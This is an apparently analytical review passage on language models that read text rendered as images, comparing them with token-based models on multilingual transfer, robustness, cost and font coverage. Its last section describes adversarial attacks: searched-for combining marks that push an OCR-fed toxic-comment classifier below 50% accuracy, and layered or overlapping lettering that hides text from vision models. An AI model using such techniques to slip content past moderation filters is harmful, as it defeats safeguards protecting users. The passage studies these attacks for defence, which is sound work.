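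Yang and colleagues attribute the first result to word pieces that English shares with related languages, which the text model can reuse. This is plausible. For the other scripts, they suggest that the pixel model picks up visual clues that the English tokenizer destroys. That is harder to believe, because a model that has never learned Chinese can't tell from a character's shape which character comes next. Russian doesn't fit the explanation either. It shares many letter shapes with English, so visual clues ought to help most there, but the pixel model's perplexity is by far the highest on Russian.

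A simpler possibility is that the pixel model spreads its probabilities more evenly when its input is unfamiliar, and so gets a smaller penalty when its predictions are wrong. In any case, a model with a perplexity in the thousands can't usefully predict the language.

### Pictures for a model that already exists

Developers can get the benefits of rendered input without training a language model from scratch. In *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025) add a small encoder to a pretrained model and use it only for text that the model's tokenizer handles badly. In translation, for example, they tokenize the instruction as usual and render only the foreign sentence as images.

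The renderer divides each foreign word into pairs of characters and draws each pair as a slice of an image. The encoder turns the slices into vectors and averages them to get one vector per word. The language model receives these vectors in place of rows from its embedding table and writes the translation in tokens.

Dividing text this way avoids the problem with Yang and colleagues' model. If "dаy" appeared in the foreign sentence, the renderer would draw dа and y, just as it would draw da and y for the normal spelling, and average the two into one vector. Because the units are words and pairs of letters, a lookalike letter doesn't move any boundary. A missing letter would change the later pairs in the same word but not those in the next word.

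In models trained mainly on English, the fallback encoder improved translation more than tokenizer-based methods, byte input, or the usual remedy of adding new tokens to the vocabulary. Using one vector per word also shortened the input, which made translation faster. These gains are for ordinary text in languages that the tokenizer handles poorly. The design should also resist lookalike characters, but the translation results don't measure this.

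### SeeTok

Many current models already have an image encoder for understanding photographs and scanned documents. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoder to read prompts. Its method, SeeTok, draws the text in letters seven pixels high on a strip 14 pixels high and 3,584 pixels long. The main version uses Qwen2.5-VL, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model's encoder divides the strip into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, each of which holds about 1.1 English tokens, and a projector merges every four patches into one vector. The language model therefore gets about one vector for every 4.4 tokens. The prompt doesn't pass through a tokenizer, so replacing a character with a lookalike of the same shape and width doesn't change the model's input.

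Qwen2.5-VL initially did much worse with questions in this form. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, its accuracy fell from 61.9% with text to 32.3% with images, when guessing would give 25%. Xing and colleagues believe that it could read the questions but had rarely encountered instructions as images. They fine-tuned it on 658,000 instructions drawn as images, with the answers as text. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

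| Test | Text | Images, before fine-tuning | Images, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 41.9 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 29.3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| PopQA (less common facts) | 24.6 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.9 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five levels) | 28.8 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| Average | 37.3 | 27.3 | 37.8 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that SeeTok matches the text version, but the averages match mainly because the SST-5 score improved so much. Without that test, the averages would be 39.4 for text and 36.1 for images. The text model in this table also had no extra training. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions on the same 145,000 examples, the averages over the five tests were 37.8 for text and 34.1 for images, and the gap on MMLU was 13 points. Reading images therefore still reduced accuracy on ordinary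 English, although more fine-tuning kept narrowing the gap on MMLU.

SeeTok did better at translation into English. Both versions trained on the same translated sentences. The quality scores come from COMET-22, a neural network that estimates how highly people would rate a translation.

| Source language | Quality, text | Quality, images | Tokens per word | Image vectors per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
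| German | 67.88 | 65.63 | 1.89 | 0.42 |
| Czech | 62.05 | 64.89 | 2.81 | 0.38 |
| Icelandic | 53.89 | 54.97 | 2.71 | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 58.12 | 68.94 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 65.33 | 71.42 | 2.53 | 0.49 |

For eight languages with less available text, including Kyrgyz and Georgian, the average quality was 58.12 with images and 54.84 with text. A word in these languages took an average of 3.88 tokens as text and 0.48 vectors as an image. The largest gain in the table was for Chinese, but something may have been wrong with the text baseline. It did worse translating from Chinese than from German, Czech or Russian, which is surprising for a model from a Chinese company.

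To test robustness, Xing and colleagues altered MMLU questions in three ways. They scrambled, inserted and deleted characters, replaced letters with similar-looking ones such as ê for e, and changed whole words by deleting them or using synonyms. SeeTok's accuracy dropped less than the text version's in every case. As with PIXEL, though, a smaller drop doesn't mean higher accuracy, because SeeTok starts 9.4 points lower. It would be more accurate than the text version only where the text version lost over 9.4 points more than SeeTok did.

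The smaller drop for changed words is also suspicious because visual similarity can't explain it. A synonym resembles the original word no more as an image than as tokens. SeeTok's lower starting accuracy or additional fine-tuning may explain some of its apparent robustness to the other changes too.

The paper also compares the internal vectors of original and altered sentences. In one altered sentence, "savoring the rich aroma and warmth" became "the rich people warmth and". The similarity to the original was 0.86 for images and 0.61 for text. The researchers count the higher value in favour of images, but the altered phrase is nonsense, so high similarity is weak evidence that the meaning survived.

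SeeTok's scores on TriviaQA and MMLU changed by no more than 0.4 points when the text was in Arial or Georgia instead of the font used in fine-tuning. MIXAR had much more trouble with an unseen font. Qwen's encoder had probably learned from documents in many fonts before Xing and colleagues used it in SeeTok.

### How accurately large models read pictures of text

SeeTok's loss on exam questions is part of a general pattern. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave vision-language models the same questions as text and as images of the text. Average accuracy was 15.2 points lower with the rendered text when the question had no accompanying picture, and 10.5 points lower when it had one, possibly because the picture could help a model work out a misread word.

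Misreading is only one of the causes. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks and found that the models were much less likely to reason step by step when a question was presented as an image. The gap varied with the task and with how the text was drawn, and it was much smaller on images of real documents. This agrees with SeeTok's results on MMLU, where fine-tuning recovered 20 of the 30 points lost. Such losses may shrink as developers train more models on instructions in image form.

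Transcription tests reading more directly. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) presents DeepSeek's transcription model as a way to store long texts compactly. The model cuts an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 vectors. Smaller images produce 100 or 64 vectors. The model transcribed English documents with about 97% precision when the text had fewer than ten times as many tokens as the image had vectors. At twenty times as many, precision was about 60%.

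Part of this accuracy comes from guessing. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR on images of the same kind of documents with misspelled words, then with random letters in place of words. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Text in the image | 64 vectors | 100 vectors | 256 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
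| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The letters were legible, since PaddleOCR, a conventional recognition program, still read 89.5% of the random text correctly. DeepSeek-OCR replaced text with more probable words, transcribing "ayreadl" as "already" and "Squeaker" as "Square". The first change corrects a typing error, but the second gets a word wrong with no indication of uncertainty. Gemini made a similar error in the water-jug puzzle, but DeepSeek-OCR had the correct letter shapes in its input.

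Liang and colleagues also report that the model failed completely on texts of about 8,000 to 10,500 tokens, and take this as evidence against storing long texts as images. But Wei and colleagues had trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it may have failed only because it can't write more text than it was trained to write.

None of these reading tests used homoglyphs. A perfect lookalike wouldn't cause further errors, but the model makes the errors described here on all text, most of which nobody has tampered with.

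### What it costs to send text as an image

Rendering also usually reduces computation when the text is long. On TriviaQA, where the prompts include passages from Wikipedia, SeeTok needed 70% fewer arithmetic operations than the same model with text input. The time to produce a 64-token answer fell by only a third, from 5.02 to 3.34 seconds.

The idea predates SeeTok. *Leveraging Visual Tokens for Extended Text Contexts in Multi-Modal Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) rendered 32 worked examples as images instead of adding them to the prompt as text. This cut the language model's text input from 426 tokens to 10, while the average score fell only from 34.4 to 33.6. The token count excludes the computation done by the separate network that processes the images. Glyph, a later system, also renders long documents as images so that more text fits into a model's input.

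For users of commercial models, the number of tokens an image uses depends on how the provider counts it. In July 2026, Bhalgami (2026, *Pixels for Programs?*) sent five files of program code to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, once as text and once as images in a compact layout. Over excerpts of 20 to 2,000 lines, the images counted as fewer input tokens in total than the text: 86.5% fewer with Anthropic, 80.6% with OpenAI and 75.8% with Google. The study didn't measure whether the models could read the code or how much the requests cost.

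The results differed greatly between long and short texts, which the totals don't show. For Google's Gemini models, an image of 20 lines used almost seven times as many tokens as the text, and images used fewer tokens only at 200 lines. The image count also didn't rise steadily with length. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 2,322 tokens for one page with 800 lines, but 516 for two pages with 1,200 lines. An image of a short comment with an insult disguised by lookalike characters could therefore use more tokens than the text, depending on the provider.

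## Transfer to unfamiliar writing systems

Correctly spelled text in an unfamiliar script can be as hard for a tokenizer to handle as altered text. BERT's tokenizer, for example, replaces most Korean words with the unknown token. A renderer can draw these words, but whether a model can use the images depends on three things.

Whether all of the text reaches the model depends mostly on the fonts used to render it. According to Hu and colleagues, MIXAR's main fonts cover all 11,172 Korean syllable characters but only about 11,900 of the 20,992 code points in Unicode's main block of Chinese characters. Most of the missing characters are rare or historic.

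Transfer also improves when the new script shares letter shapes with one the model was trained on, as Cyrillic does with Latin. But shared shapes can also cause errors, since the Cyrillic р looks like a Latin p but stands for an r.

Finally, the model has to know the language. It can't tell from the shape of "град" that the word means "city", but it can learn this from ordinary text during pretraining or from labelled examples during fine-tuning. Most of the tests below include fine-tuning in the language being tested, so a good score may only mean that the model received readable input and had enough examples to learn from.

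### PIXEL in 14 scripts

Rust and colleagues tested PIXEL in 32 languages and 14 scripts. PIXEL and BERT were both pretrained on text that was only about 0.05% non-English. They then fine-tuned both models on labelled sentences in each language. The table shows the percentage of words that the model labelled with the correct part of speech, then the percentage for which it correctly identified both the word each one depends on and the type of dependency. The second column gives the share of unknown tokens in BERT's input.

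| Language | Unknown tokens | Parts of speech, BERT | Parts of speech, PIXEL | Dependencies, BERT | Dependencies, PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.8% | 95.4 | 95.7 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| Vietnamese | 4.5% | 84.5 | 85.7 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Hindi | 32.6% | 86.4 | 96.3 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| Japanese | 45.5% | 87.9 | 97.2 | 73.8 | 90.7 |
| Chinese | 73.2% | 58.6 | 92.8 | 28.8 | 73.7 |
| Tamil | 82.3% | 45.4 | 81.0 | 15.2 | 52.6 |
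| Korean | 84.7% | 60.0 | 94.2 | 30.2 | 78.5 |
| Coptic | 93.6% | 26.5 | 96.0 | 13.0 | 83.5 |

PIXEL's lead over BERT grew with the share of unknown tokens, with a correlation of 0.9 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.95 for dependency parsing. In Arabic and Vietnamese, where BERT's tokenizer could represent nearly all of the text, the two models performed almost equally well.

The large differences therefore mainly show what happens when a model doesn't receive the words. PIXEL learned to label Coptic from labelled Coptic sentences, so the differences don't show that it knew any Coptic beforehand. A tokenizer with byte fallback would also have avoided the unknown tokens, but this comparison doesn't include one.

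A test of recognising names in ten African languages includes CANINE, a model that reads code points. On Amharic, whose script BERT's vocabulary doesn't cover, BERT scored 0 and PIXEL scored 47.7. The basic version of CANINE did worse than PIXEL, even though it had been pretrained on many languages, and a version with extra features for short character sequences did about as well as PIXEL. Reading code points, like rendering text, can therefore avoid BERT's complete failure.

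The other nine languages use the Latin alphabet, and BERT beat PIXEL in all of them. The difference was 1.9 points in Luganda and 8.3 in Nigerian Pidgin, which is based on English. If the tokenizer can represent a language, rendering text as images doesn't seem to help with this task.

Question answering in Korean shows how much depends on labelled examples. The scores are F1:

| Test | Korean training examples | BERT | PIXEL | mBERT |
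|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | about 1,600 | 12.4 | 26.1 | 64.8 |
| KorQuAD | about 60,000 | 14.9 | 78.0 | 90.0 |

PIXEL did far better on the test with more training data, while BERT hardly improved because its input still consisted mostly of unknown tokens. mBERT, whose pretraining data included Korean, scored 39 points higher than PIXEL on the first test and 12 points higher on the second. The tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that enough labelled examples can partly make up for a lack of pretraining on the language. Many languages with rare scripts don't have that much labelled data.

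Rust and colleagues also tested PIXEL and BERT on text that switches between two languages. The two models scored within 1.5 points of each other in four of the five tests. In the fifth, recognising names in a mixture of standard and Egyptian Arabic, PIXEL scored 63.7 and BERT scored 59.4.

### What shared shapes contribute

Translation was an early test of whether knowledge of one script can help with another. Salesky, Verma and colleagues (2023) extended the visual translation system to many source languages in *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer*. They reported that it needed less data to adapt to new scripts than a subword system with new tokens added to its vocabulary. The fallback encoder in *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback* may benefit in a similar way from related shapes learned in other languages.

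Kesen, Lotz and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models*, examined this more systematically. They pretrained PIXEL-M4, which renders two characters per patch, on equal amounts of English, Hindi, Ukrainian and simplified Chinese, which use four different scripts. They compared it with a pixel model of the same design trained only on English and with versions of BERT each trained on one language. For each test language, they used the BERT for the closest script, such as the Hindi version for Tamil, or the English version if no script was close.

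One test was SIB-200, in which a model assigns a sentence to one of seven topics after fine-tuning on about 700 examples in the same language. For each topic, precision (P) is the share of sentences assigned to the topic that belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of sentences belonging to the topic that the model assigned to it. The topic's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and the reported score, macro F1, is the average over the seven topics. Random guessing scores about 14 out of 100.

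| Test language | Link to PIXEL-M4's pretraining | English-only pixel model | PIXEL-M4 | BERT version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | included | 44.4 | 80.5 | 86.5 (Ukrainian) |
| Russian | same script | 37.7 | 74.7 | 83.8 (Ukrainian) |
| Kyrgyz | same script | 47.1 | 62.9 | 73.5 (Ukrainian) |
| Japanese | related script | 41.0 | 65.0 | 78.9 (Chinese) |
| Tamil | related script | 39.7 | 64.5 | 48.6 (Hindi) |
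| Bengali | related script | 31.7 | 46.2 | 38.4 (Hindi) |
| Korean | unrelated script | 37.8 | 64.7 | 15.4 (English) |
| Armenian | unrelated script | 37.3 | 44.8 | 36.5 (English) |
| Greek | unrelated script | 34.3 | 36.9 | 32.6 (English) |

Each language has 204 test sentences, so a score has a standard error of roughly three points. The gain in Greek could be due to chance, but most of the other gains are too large for that.

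It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from character shapes. PIXEL-M4 gained 37.0 points in Russian but only 15.8 in Kyrgyz, although both languages use Cyrillic. Unlike Kyrgyz, Russian is closely related to Ukrainian, so knowledge of Ukrainian words and grammar probably helped. But this doesn't explain why Tamil gained more than Bengali, which is closer to Hindi in both script and vocabulary, or why Korean gained 26.9 points without a related script or language in the training data.

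The two models' training texts differ in variety as well as language, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to particular scripts. PIXEL-M4 was trained on each of its texts once, while the English-only model was trained for about ten passes over a much smaller collection of encyclopedia articles and books.

Across all 23 languages, PIXEL-M4 averaged 58.7, compared with 55.3 for the BERT versions and 46.0 for the English-only pixel model. But a BERT trained on the language's script scored higher than PIXEL-M4 in Russian, Kyrgyz and Japanese. PIXEL-M4's advantage was in scripts that the available BERT could not represent well. PIXEL-M4 is still useful because it covered all the languages with one model, while the BERT results required four.

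Multilingual pretraining helped less when there was more labelled data, as the Korean question-answering results would suggest. After training on large datasets for recognising names in Indian languages, PIXEL-M4 scored 78.5 in Bengali, and the pixel model pretrained only on English scored 78.0. PIXEL-M4's lead widened when Kesen and colleagues cut the training sets to between 1,024 and 8,192 examples, especially at the smallest sizes.

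Dialects allow a more direct test of shared shapes, because the model has already been trained on the script and on a closely related standard language. The Swiss German word for "house", for instance, is "Huus", where standard German has "Haus". In *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* (2024), Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues pretrained a pixel model on the same German text as two German versions of BERT. They fine-tuned the models on standard German and tested them on dialects. The pixel model did better at labelling parts of speech, analysing sentence structure and recognising what a user wants from a digital assistant, though it had no such advantage on standard German. It did worse at classifying the topics of dialect texts.

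All the letters were in BERT's vocabulary, so missing characters can't explain the pixel model's lead. A more likely reason is that dialect spellings, like typing errors, break words into unfamiliar tokens but leave much of the rendered image unchanged. The pixel model's advantage was again mainly on tasks that depend on grammar and word forms.

### MIXAR and a text model with the same training data

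PIXEL-M4 and BERT differ in training data as well as input. MIXAR and the token model MGPT-2 allow a cleaner comparison because they share their training text. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned both on SIB-200 in their eight pretraining languages and in 14 languages absent from pretraining.

In the paper's main comparison, MIXAR's best score on the unseen languages was 29.9, from the 116M model after reinforcement learning, and MGPT-2 scored 26.2. Two MIXAR models scored higher before reinforcement learning, at 30.9 and 32.9. Reinforcement learning lowered the average on unseen languages in two of the three models, so training a model to write legibly may reduce its ability to adapt.

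The last two columns below, calculated here from the paper's results, divide the unseen languages by script. Finnish, Turkish and Uzbek use the Latin alphabet, as do five of MIXAR's pretraining languages.

| Model | Seen languages | All 14 unseen | 3 in Latin script | 11 in other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGPT-2 (124M) | 77.8 | 26.2 | 43.5 | 21.5 |
| MIXAR 113M, first stage | 70.7 | 30.9 | 55.2 | 24.2 |
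| MIXAR 116M, first stage | 69.8 | 29.5 | 53.9 | 22.9 |
| MIXAR 477M, first stage | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58.3 | 26.0 |
| MIXAR 113M, second stage | 70.3 | 28.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| MIXAR 116M, second stage | 67.1 | 29.9 | 54.8 | 23.1 |
| MIXAR 477M, second stage | 78.5 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 22.6 |

MIXAR's average gains were larger in Latin-script languages than in others, although Hu and colleagues conclude that it gained most on the scripts most distant from its training data. The 116M model with the headline score led MGPT-2 by 11.3 points in the Latin-script languages and by 1.6 in the rest, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. The paper's examples of large gains include Uzbek, where the 477M model led by 14.8 points, but its tables list Uzbek under Latin script. The other examples are Tibetan, Kyrgyz and Armenian, with gains of 7.2 to 7.7 points.

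After reinforcement learning, the 477M model trailed MGPT-2 by more than two points in four of the unseen languages: Hindi (16.3 to 23.0), Hebrew (19.1 to 24.1), Ukrainian (21.0 to 25.4) and Tamil (23.7 to 26.3). The paper uses SIB-200, as Kesen and colleagues did, so its measure is probably also macro F1, on which random guessing scores about 14. Neither MIXAR nor MGPT-2 did much better than that in scripts other than Latin.

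The models' fine-tuning may partly explain these low scores. In Kesen and colleagues' test, English BERT scored 32.6 in Greek, 32.7 in Hebrew and 36.5 in Armenian, although it had learned none of these languages. The 477M MIXAR model scored 23.2, 19.1 and 22.3 after its second stage. Since a model with no relevant training can score higher on the same benchmark, small differences between MIXAR and MGPT-2 are weak evidence of how well either input format suits an unfamiliar script.

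MIXAR's advantage on unseen languages also disappeared on XNLI, the inference test in which guessing scores 33.3%. For each of ten languages, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 393,000 machine-translated examples. In the five unseen languages, the 477M MIXAR model averaged 62.8% after its second stage, and MGPT-2 averaged 63.9%. An older network with no language-model pretraining reached 64.3%.

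Hu and colleagues suggest that so many examples made pretraining less important, and the older network's score supports this. They also point out that most of the unseen XNLI languages are European and share letters or words with the pretraining languages, which would help a tokenizer. The Urdu scores suggest that this is not the main reason. Urdu uses an Arabic-based script, yet MIXAR scored 51.8% and MGPT-2 56.1%, the largest gap in MGPT-2's favour among the five languages.

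On languages that both models had seen, the token-based model did better at equal size. MGPT-2 averaged 77.8 on SIB-200, about 11 points more than the 116M-parameter MIXAR model after its second training stage. MIXAR needed 477M parameters to match that score.

### Learning a task in English and using it in another language

Fine-tuning in the test language can hide how little a model had learned beforehand. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models only on English examples and tested them in other languages, an approach called zero-shot transfer. For XNLI, they used 20,000 examples. The average covers German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and all figures are accuracy in percent.

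| Model | Pretraining languages | English | Average of the other five | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 76.8 | 37.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| PIXEL | English | 65.7 | 43.5 | 41.4 | 33.5 |
| RoBERTa | English | 83.2 | 50.6 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| PIXEL-M4 | 4 | 62.1 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 40.4 |
| mBERT | 104 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| XLM-R | about 100 | 77.7 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 69.7 |

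PIXEL beat BERT in the other languages despite scoring 11 points lower in English. Much of its lead came from French (50.2 to 38.7) and Spanish (49.1 to 40.5), which share an alphabet and many similar words with English. In Chinese, PIXEL's accuracy was the same as guessing. It received every character, but it could not have learned what the characters mean from its pretraining or fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' English-trained pixel model had a similar problem with Chinese.

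RoBERTa also reads tokens and is nominally an English model, yet it scored seven points higher than PIXEL on average and did better in every language except Russian. Its tokenizer works on bytes, so it never produces an unknown token, and its much larger training collection probably contained more stray text in other languages. PIXEL's lead over BERT may therefore be due more to BERT's particular tokenizer and training data than to its use of tokens.

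In a second test, models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, a task where guessing scores 50%. PIXEL averaged 71.1% across six languages, compared with 66.4% for BERT, 73.9% for RoBERTa, 80.4% for mBERT and 83.5% for XLM-R. PIXEL narrowly beat RoBERTa in Korean, 61.9% to 61.6%.

Results on SIB-200 were more mixed. After fine-tuning in English, BERT did better than PIXEL in German and French, and PIXEL did better in Spanish and Russian. Both failed in Korean, where BERT scored 3.6 and PIXEL 7.1, compared with 81.9 for mBERT. If seven topics are equally common, a model that always predicts the same one has a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1 for that topic, which gives an F1 of 0.25. The other six topics get 0, so macro F1 is 0.25/7, or 3.6%. This matches BERT's score, so BERT was apparently not distinguishing between Korean sentences.

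Tang and colleagues describe PIXEL's transfer as effective, which is fair only relative to BERT. Comparing the two shows which kind of input causes fewer problems when a model hasn't been trained on the language. A developer who needs a model for Russian would do better to use one trained on Russian, such as mBERT or XLM-R, both of which use tokens.

For languages with plenty of digital text, a model's training data matters far more than whether its input is pixels or tokens. On XNLI, replacing BERT with PIXEL raised the average by 5.9 points, while replacing it with mBERT raised it by 29.9. Some of mBERT's gain may come from representing the text better with its larger vocabulary, but PIXEL and RoBERTa could represent the text too, and they still scored 24 and 17 points lower than mBERT.

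Multilingual models don't have this advantage in languages missing from their training data, and if their tokenizer also lacks the script, they may do no better than BERT did in Amharic. Rendering is more attractive in such cases, although character-level and byte-level models can also represent the text.

Pixel models can also be trained on several languages, but the results so far are modest. PIXEL-M4 averaged only 1.2 points more than PIXEL on XNLI. Even in Chinese, one of its four pretraining languages, it scored 26 points below mBERT. Its low score in English suggests that it had not learned the inference task well, and so had less to transfer to other languages. Tang and colleagues give the same explanation, which is consistent with PIXEL's difficulties with fine-tuning.

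## How rendered text can fail or be attacked

Rendering removes every change that doesn't alter the picture of a text, such as an added zero-width space, but keeps visible changes. The same code points can also produce different pictures, a problem that token models don't have. The table sorts changes by their effect on the code points, the picture and a reader's understanding.

| Change | Example | Code points | Picture | Reader's understanding |
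|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | zero-width space inside "day" | different | same | same |
| Exact lookalike | "dаy" with a Cyrillic а | different | same | same |
| Small mark | "dạy" with a dot under the a | different | slightly different | same |
| Misspelling | "dya" | different | different | usually the same |
| Phonetic respelling | "nite" for "night" | different | very different | same |
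| New font | "day" in imitation handwriting | same | different | same |
| Same shape, other language | Russian "сор" for English "cop" | different | same | different |
| Different word | "bay" for "day" | different | slightly different | different |

A stray mark on a letter and a change to a different word can each alter only a few pixels, so a pixel model has to learn which changes affect the meaning. This depends on the language. In English text, "dạy" is probably "day" with a stray dot, but in Vietnamese it means "teach".

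### A few marks on a sentence

Unicode has 256 combining marks, which a program draws on or around the preceding letter. They are meant for accents and similar signs, but any mark can follow any letter. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues used 73 of them to attack systems that read rendered text. Four of the five researchers had recommended text recognition as a defense in an earlier paper, *Bad Characters*.

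A search program looked for the marks and positions that did the most harm, using only the output of the system under attack. The researchers limited it to a budget of zero to five marks per text and attacked 500 texts at each budget. With five marks, the results were:

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, a text-recognition model | edit distance | 0 | 12 | – |
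| English–French translator reading TrOCR's output | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| Toxic-comment classifier reading TrOCR's output | correct labels (%) | 87.6 | 31.8 | 63.7% |
| German–English translator working on images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |

The edit distance is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output. If TrOCR had missed the five marks but read every letter correctly, the distance would have been at most 5. It was higher, so the marks also made TrOCR misread letters.

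Two marks were enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 50%. It labelled some toxic sentences as harmless and some harmless ones as toxic. For example, it labelled "I'll reply on your talk page" as toxic after a few marks were added.

The translator that works on images uses the design of Salesky, Etter and Post. In their test, Arabic vowel marks lowered the score by at most 4 BLEU points. Those marks were in their normal spelling positions, whereas the search could use the worst combination it found. The two results are compatible because a model can handle ordinary marks well and still fail on a few chosen ones.

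Boucher and colleagues' results show that rendering isn't a complete defense. But they didn't run the same search against ordinary subword versions of these systems, so their results don't show whether rendered text is easier or harder to attack this way than tokens.

The researchers ran an online survey, with 194 usable responses, to find out whether people could still read the altered text. Participants retyped five short sentences without the marks and judged whether 12 others were toxic. For the retyped sentences with published figures, between 93.3% and 97.9% of the answers were correct. Mistakes were mostly similar words, such as "tube" for "tub". When judging toxicity, between 80.4% and 99.5% of participants chose the correct label, depending on the sentence. The lowest figure was for a mild insult about a band, so some participants may have read it correctly but not found it toxic.

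This is good evidence that people can read such sentences, but weaker evidence about the 500 texts in each experiment, because the researchers picked the toxicity examples by hand and didn't test the same sentences without marks. They also told participants to ignore the marks when retyping, and a person skimming a page might find the marks harder to ignore.

### Newer models and altered images

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this search on current vision-language models. In the closest test, by Xing and colleagues, accented letters harmed SeeTok less than the same base model with text input. But they placed the accents at random, at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the test measures average damage, not the damage a search could cause.

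*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) studies attackers who can edit a document's image directly, making tiny pixel changes so that a recognition model outputs the wrong text, for example in a contract or an invoice. An attacker who can only submit text to someone else's renderer has less freedom, because they can only change the image through characters that the renderer can draw.

Some images are easy for people and very hard for current models. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, used a font that draws one text in thin, sharp outlines and a second, in the same place, in soft shading. They showed 300 such images at two sizes to ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The figures are percentages of texts read without error.

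| Layer | Image size in pixels | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 512 × 512 | 99.7 | 80.3–99.7 |
| Shading | 512 × 512 | 96.3 | 0–1.0 |
| Outlines | 64 × 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Shading | 64 × 64 | 98.7 | 93.7–100 |

The models could read the shaded letters when the image was shrunk enough to remove the outlines. At full size, they read the outlines and missed the shading, even when the prompt explained where to look. Some then got a few of the shaded letters right and guessed the rest, but most answers had nothing to do with the hidden text.

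A program that shrinks images before passing them on could therefore change which message a model receives. Reading each image at both sizes would recover nearly all of both texts in this dataset, though the researchers didn't test a system that does so. They also used only one style of lettering.

*Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results earlier, using two kinds of image. In one, the halves of an eight-letter English word overlapped in different colours, such as "hard" in red and "ware" in green. For the other, the researchers cut up the characters of Chinese idioms and joined parts of two characters into one. GPT-5 did best on the English words, getting about 20% right when the prompt explained the task. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right. The ten human readers scored 100%, but native speakers can complete a familiar idiom from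 a few recognisable parts, so they may not have made out every character.

These tests are more relevant to models that read screenshots and scanned pages than to a model with its own renderer. If a developer draws incoming text in a fixed font and a single colour, nobody can submit overlapping red and green letters.

### When the renderer loses or changes text

A renderer can only draw characters for which it has a glyph. Many programs draw an empty box for any other character. If two rare Chinese characters both become the same box, the model can't distinguish them, just as BERT can't distinguish two words that have both become the unknown token. Such characters are out-of-vocabulary in the strict sense, because the font serves as the vocabulary. The loss is usually smaller than in BERT, because the box replaces one character rather than the whole word.

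Hu and colleagues list the coverage of the two main fonts in MIXAR's renderer. The renderer usually uses Pixeloid Sans, and it uses Go Noto Current for characters that Pixeloid Sans lacks.

| Unicode block | Code points | Pixeloid Sans | Go Noto Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Latin | 128 | 95 | 98 |
| Cyrillic, with supplement | 304 | 174 | 304 |
| Armenian | 96 | 1 | 91 |
| Arabic | 256 | 0 | 255 |
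| Devanagari (used for Hindi) | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| Thai | 128 | 1 | 87 |
| Korean syllables | 11,172 | 0 | 11,172 |
| Main block of Chinese characters | 20,992 | 2 | 11,928 |

Some apparent gaps are harmless. The Basic Latin block contains only 95 printable characters, and Unicode has assigned only 87 of the 128 code points in the Thai block. But the 9,064 missing Chinese characters are a real gap, because rare characters occur in names and old texts, where context may not reveal which one is missing.

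Using a second font prevents boxes but can make a lookalike look different from the letter it imitates. The argument that a lookalike leaves the picture unchanged depends on one font drawing both letters. If the main font has a Latin letter but not its lookalike, the second font draws the lookalike, perhaps with thicker strokes or a different width. The model then receives a visibly different image, though a reader whose device draws both letters in one font may see no difference.

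The substitute font can also vary between computers. Many programs look for missing characters in the fonts installed on the machine, so two servers may turn the same text into different images without warning. A developer could then test a model on one set of images and run it on another. Hu and colleagues avoid this by supplying a fixed set of fonts with their renderer, which never uses the machine's own fonts and reports any character it can't draw.

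Long texts need to be split into several images, which can also damage the text. Boucher and colleagues show that a careless cut can divide a letter between two images. Even a cut between letters can divide a word, so the model has to recognise each part without the other.

### Small pictures and unfamiliar fonts

Low resolution can merge the strokes of a dense character. The Chinese character 量 ("quantity") has nine horizontal lines. A picture eight pixels high can fit at most four lines with blank rows between them, so some of the nine must run together or disappear. A picture 32 pixels high has enough room for all nine.

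Hu and colleagues gave MIXAR larger patches for this reason, but their results for sorting sentences by topic don't show the expected benefit. The scores below are averages for Chinese, Japanese and Korean after the first training stage.

| Model | Patch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MIXAR, 113M parameters | 8 × 8 | 57.4 |
| MIXAR, 116M parameters | 32 × 32 | 51.5 |
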